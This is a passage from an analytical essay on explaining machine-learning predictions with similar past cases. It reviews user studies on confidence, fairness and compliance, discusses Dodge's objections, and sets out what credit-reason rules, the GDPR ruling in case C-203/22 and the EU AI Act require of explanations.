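This is awkward for anyone who wants explanations to be informative, since the opposite case helps to show where the prediction would change. But the participants may have been right to react this way, because about half of the predictions were wrong, although nobody told them so, and they had good reason to trust the system less. Gates and colleagues describe an earlier study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh in which opposite cases had little effect overall but were useful to people who thought a recommendation was wrong.

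*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) reports a preliminary evaluation in which notes of caution damaged users' confidence when the system was uncertain. A warning that the nearest case is unusually far away would probably lower their confidence too. Such a warning is meant to do this, but a developer who judges explanations by how much confidence they create would have a reason to remove it.

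### Fairness

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people about invented decisions that had gone against someone, such as a refused loan or an expensive insurance quote. They compared explanations based on similar cases with three other kinds: lists of each input's influence, statistics for demographic groups, and sensitivity explanations, which stated how much an input would have to change to alter the decision.

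One online study split 325 people into five groups. Four groups each saw one kind of explanation for 12 decisions, and the fifth saw none. The kind of explanation made little difference, with significant effects only for loans. In a second study, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same refusal, as if four lenders or insurers had each turned the person down. When the explanation was similar cases, participants consistently thought the factors less appropriate and the process less fair than when it was a sensitivity explanation. In the loan decisions, they also thought the outcome less deserved. So people judged similar cases more harshly mainly when they could compare them with another kind of explanation.

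Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people in a laboratory. One objected that Jing would not necessarily perform badly just because Joel had, since other things might have influenced Joel. This is a sound objection to relying on a single case, and it also applies to the insurance example. Sarah, a customer who does not qualify for the cheapest premium, reads that Claire had an accident and was similar to her in age, experience, mileage, speeding and night driving. Sarah cannot tell from this whether driving less at night would help her qualify.

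Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, repeated the comparison with a real model, a logistic regression that predicted whether defendants would reoffend and had an accuracy of about 67 per cent. Each of 160 online workers saw one of the four kinds of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. The similar-case explanation usually gave the percentage of people with identical features who had the predicted outcome.

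Participants rated similar cases as less fair than influence explanations (p = 0.06) and demographic ones (p = 0.08), but these differences appeared only after the analysis accounted for people's existing views. Dodge and colleagues report no such difference between similar cases and sensitivity explanations. The evidence that people find similar cases the least fair of the four explanation types is therefore fairly weak.

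The comments are more revealing than the ratings. One participant thought the prediction unfair to a defendant "because she was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. In fact, the model had learned one set of coefficients from 4,222 records and applied them to her features, without comparing her to those 22 people. The explanation had led the participant to a false belief about how the model worked, and the participant judged the model by that belief.

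Some participants saw support that was even weaker. Besides the 16 per cent of test records for which most identical people had the opposite outcome, Dodge and colleagues found that for 24 per cent the share with the predicted outcome was between 45 and 55 per cent. (The two groups overlap.)

Some of these predictions were unfair, so a low fairness rating does not necessarily mean the explanation was at fault. For 23 test records, changing the defendant's race changed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than others, and the gap was larger with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations (p = 0.02). The gap was also larger with similar cases than with influence explanations, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07).

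A reader of a sensitivity explanation learns that a white defendant with the same record would have received the opposite prediction. A similar-case explanation shows only that identical people were almost evenly split, which is common near the decision boundary. A reader could correctly conclude from it that the prediction was doubtful without learning that race had determined it.

### Insulin advice

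van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, came closest to testing whether people can identify the feature that matters. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had diabetes and received advice from a fictitious system to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as temperature, hours of sleep and planned alcohol, and a fixed rule about one of them decided the advice. Participants saw a rule, a pair of past examples or no explanation.

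In the first experiment, 45 people practised on 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice for 30 new ones and chose the decisive factor in each. People who had seen no explanations picked the right factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Explanations that gave rules improved this significantly, but explanations that gave examples did not (p = 0.80). Neither kind helped people predict the advice.

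The examples suited the task better than an ordinary list of neighbours. Each pair had one example that resembled the current situation and had the same advice, and another just across the decision boundary that had the opposite advice. For instance, when the advice was to take a lower dose because the day was cold, one example was the previous day, which was similarly cold, and the other was a hot day two months earlier, when the advice was to take a normal dose. The researchers wrote these pairs by hand around the decisive factor, which a real search for similar cases would not identify.

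The result is not conclusive. Each group had only about 15 people, and the situations were so intuitive that they left little room for improvement. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that people might need more practice to work out a boundary from examples.

The second experiment measured how 45 other people used the advice, which was correct two-thirds of the time. Participants followed it more often when it came with examples (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049) than when it came without an explanation. The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups.

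Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure counted right and wrong advice together, but one can work out what it implies, because there were only two possible doses. Let F be the share of advice that people followed and A the share of their decisions that were correct. If they followed a share c of the correct advice and w of the wrong advice, then

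$$F=\tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac{1}{3}w,\qquad A=\tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac{1}{3}(1-w)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$w=\tfrac{3}{2}(F-A)+\tfrac{1}{2}$$

So people followed more of the wrong advice if F rose by more than A. For example, if F rose by 10 percentage points and accuracy stayed the same, people would have followed 15 points more of the wrong advice and 7.5 points more of the correct advice. The group with examples was slightly, but not significantly, more accurate, so the true increase for wrong advice is uncertain.

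Rules also made people more compliant, but they helped people identify the decisive factor, whereas examples increased compliance without a measurable gain in understanding. People's own sense of how well they understood the system did not correlate with either test.

### Highlighting part of a case

Since a similar case does not show which feature matters, the obvious remedy is to mark that feature. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) presents a method that draws a box around an important region of an image and another around the matching region of a similar training image. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network mistakes a zebra for a fence, and the boxes suggest that it relied on the blue background and the grass.

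They tested a version with one highlighted region on 163 people. Each participant saw 24 misclassified images, half with boxes and half without, and eight correctly classified ones. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the network's label was correct.

The results are hard to interpret. Kenny and colleagues report a significant difference between two sets of images (average ratings of 1.93 and 1.77), but both sets had boxes, so the difference does not show the effect of adding them. A later analysis looked at four ambiguous images from one set, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". Boxes raised the average rating for these from 2.83 to 3.04. The test was one-tailed (p = 0.036), and the researchers chose these images after seeing the ratings.

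Kenny and colleagues regard the increase as better calibration, because "lemon" is a defensible label for a picture that contains lemons. That seems reasonable for the pie. But participants judged only whether labels were correct, not what the network had used to choose them, so the study does not show whether the boxes would help people notice that a network recognises fences by their grass.

### Inferring the wrong feature

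The table shows what the studies measured.

| Study | Conviction or approval | Understanding of the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | cases convinced more than rules | not measured | not measured |
| Bridge and Cummins | cases near the boundary often preferred | not measured | not measured |
| Gates and colleagues | opposite case lowered ratings | not measured | not measured |
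| Binns and colleagues | cases rated below sensitivity explanations | self-rated only | not measured |
| Dodge and colleagues | cases rated slightly less fair | comments only | not measured |
| van der Waa and colleagues | examples increased compliance | no better than no explanation | no significant gain |
| Kenny and colleagues | not measured | not measured | boxes made some wrong labels seem less wrong |

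None of these studies tested whether similar cases lead readers to choose a particular wrong feature. Van der Waa and colleagues counted how often people chose the right factor, but did not report whether examples led those who chose wrongly to choose the same wrong factor.

For the electricity models, part of the answer follows without an experiment. T + 20 and H − 20 produce the same forecast and the same two similar days. If 70 per cent of readers say that temperature was responsible, 70 per cent will be right about the first model and 30 per cent about the second, an average of 50 per cent. Any other split would give the same average, because readers see the same thing in both cases.

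An experiment could still show how confident readers are. Researchers could show them the two days, ask which feature the model used, and offer "these cases do not show it" as an answer. The explanation would be misleading in practice if most people confidently named temperature, but only incomplete if they answered that the cases do not show it.

### Dodge's case against similar cases

Dodge draws on several of these studies to argue that developers should generally choose other kinds of explanation. The paper gives four reasons: people dislike similar cases as explanations, distance is a poor guide to meaning, a few examples are weak evidence for a strong claim, and developers often cannot keep or disclose the training records.

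The claim about dislike goes further than the evidence. The two fairness studies give it some support, but Dodge does not discuss Cunningham and colleagues' opposite result for conviction. Popularity is also a poor test of an explanation, because the most popular one could be the one that best hides a model's mistakes.

The argument about distance is stronger. Moving a given distance from one query may never change the prediction, while moving the same distance from another crosses the decision boundary.

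Taking similarity from the model weakens this objection. Suppose a network's last step computes a score s(x) = w·h(x) + b from the hidden representation h(x), and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. For any record y,

$$|s(x)-s(y)|\le\lVert w\rVert\,d_h(x,y)$$

So the model must give the record the same class as the query if their distance in the hidden layer is less than |s(x)|/‖w‖. If ‖w‖ is 2, this safe distance is 2 for a query with a score of 4 and 0.1 for a query with a score of 0.2. A record at a hidden distance of 1 must therefore get the same class as the first query, but not necessarily the second, and the system can calculate and report the safe distance for each query.

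The guarantee covers the class the model predicts for the record, which may differ from the recorded outcome. Like any comparison of hidden representations, it also does not show which feature matters.

Dodge also points out that distances may change completely when the data lack relevant features. A chess position contains everything that determines the good moves, so similar positions may well call for similar play, but the description of Claire omits her appetite for risk and how much she drinks. Taking similarity from the model cannot help, because the model lacks this information too. The objection counts against using Claire's accident to predict Sarah's, but it matters less when the question is only how the model treats Sarah, because a feature that the model never receives cannot directly affect its output.

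Dodge compares explanations with the standards of proof in law and calls similar cases a form of "proof by example", a well-known fallacy. A handful of cases should not count as proof that a system is fit for use, but a case can support a more modest claim about one prediction. If 12 of the 22 people identical to a defendant reoffended, a standard 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 35 to 73 per cent. This is weak evidence that the defendant will reoffend, and a judge would benefit from knowing how weak it is.

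The same reply applies to what Dodge calls self-refuting explanations, in which most of the similar people had the opposite outcome. They explain the model poorly, but they may be useful warnings about the prediction. A system that displayed only supportive cases would look more coherent, but it would hide the conflicting cases from users.

The main objection that still holds is to presenting similar cases as the way the system reached its decision. The participant who thought the model had compared a defendant with 22 people shows that this can mislead readers. A label such as "people with the same record, whom the model did not consult individually" might reduce the confusion, but that would also need testing.

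### When the law requires reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to reasons, whether or not a similar case would convince them. Under the Act's implementing rule, Regulation B, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot just reply that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score.

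The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A typical reason is that the balances on the applicant's credit cards are too high compared with their limits.

A similar case alone would not satisfy this rule. Suppose a lender writes that an earlier applicant with similar income, debts and payment history failed to repay. The letter lists three features without identifying any of them as a principal reason. A lender that scored only income and one that scored only debt could send the same letter, although the rule requires them to give different reasons.

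The commentary suggests ways to choose the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If the score is a linear function of the features, the gap between a factor's points and that average equals the factor's interventional SHAP score. Another is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Both methods compare the applicant with other applicants, but the applicant receives a list of factors, not a description of another person.

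Even a lender that used k-NN would have to name factors. Listing the neighbours would accurately explain the vote's result, but the lender would need a further calculation, such as a comparison with the nearest approved applicants, to find the principal reasons. It could still add a similar case to the letter, as long as this did not reveal another customer's identity.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

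The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

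That suggestion is close to the definition of a driver, and it describes a sensitivity explanation almost exactly. A similar past customer does not provide this information. If a logistic regression or a neural network produced the credit assessment, a later search for similar customers would not be part of that procedure either.

Similar cases better explain the decisions of a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) system, because the system uses them to decide. Its operator could accurately describe the procedure by saying that the system compares each applicant with, say, the five most similar past customers, and by listing the features and their weights. The applicant would still need to know what change in income or debt would have altered the neighbours' vote, which requires the nearest counterfactual as well as the neighbours.

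Similar cases also contain information about other people, a difficulty that a statement about the applicant's own data avoids. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal third parties' protected data or trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. A lender that explained its decisions by citing similar customers could face this problem with every refusal.

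Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A similar case might illustrate such an explanation, but the applicant would still have to guess which of the shared features were the main elements.
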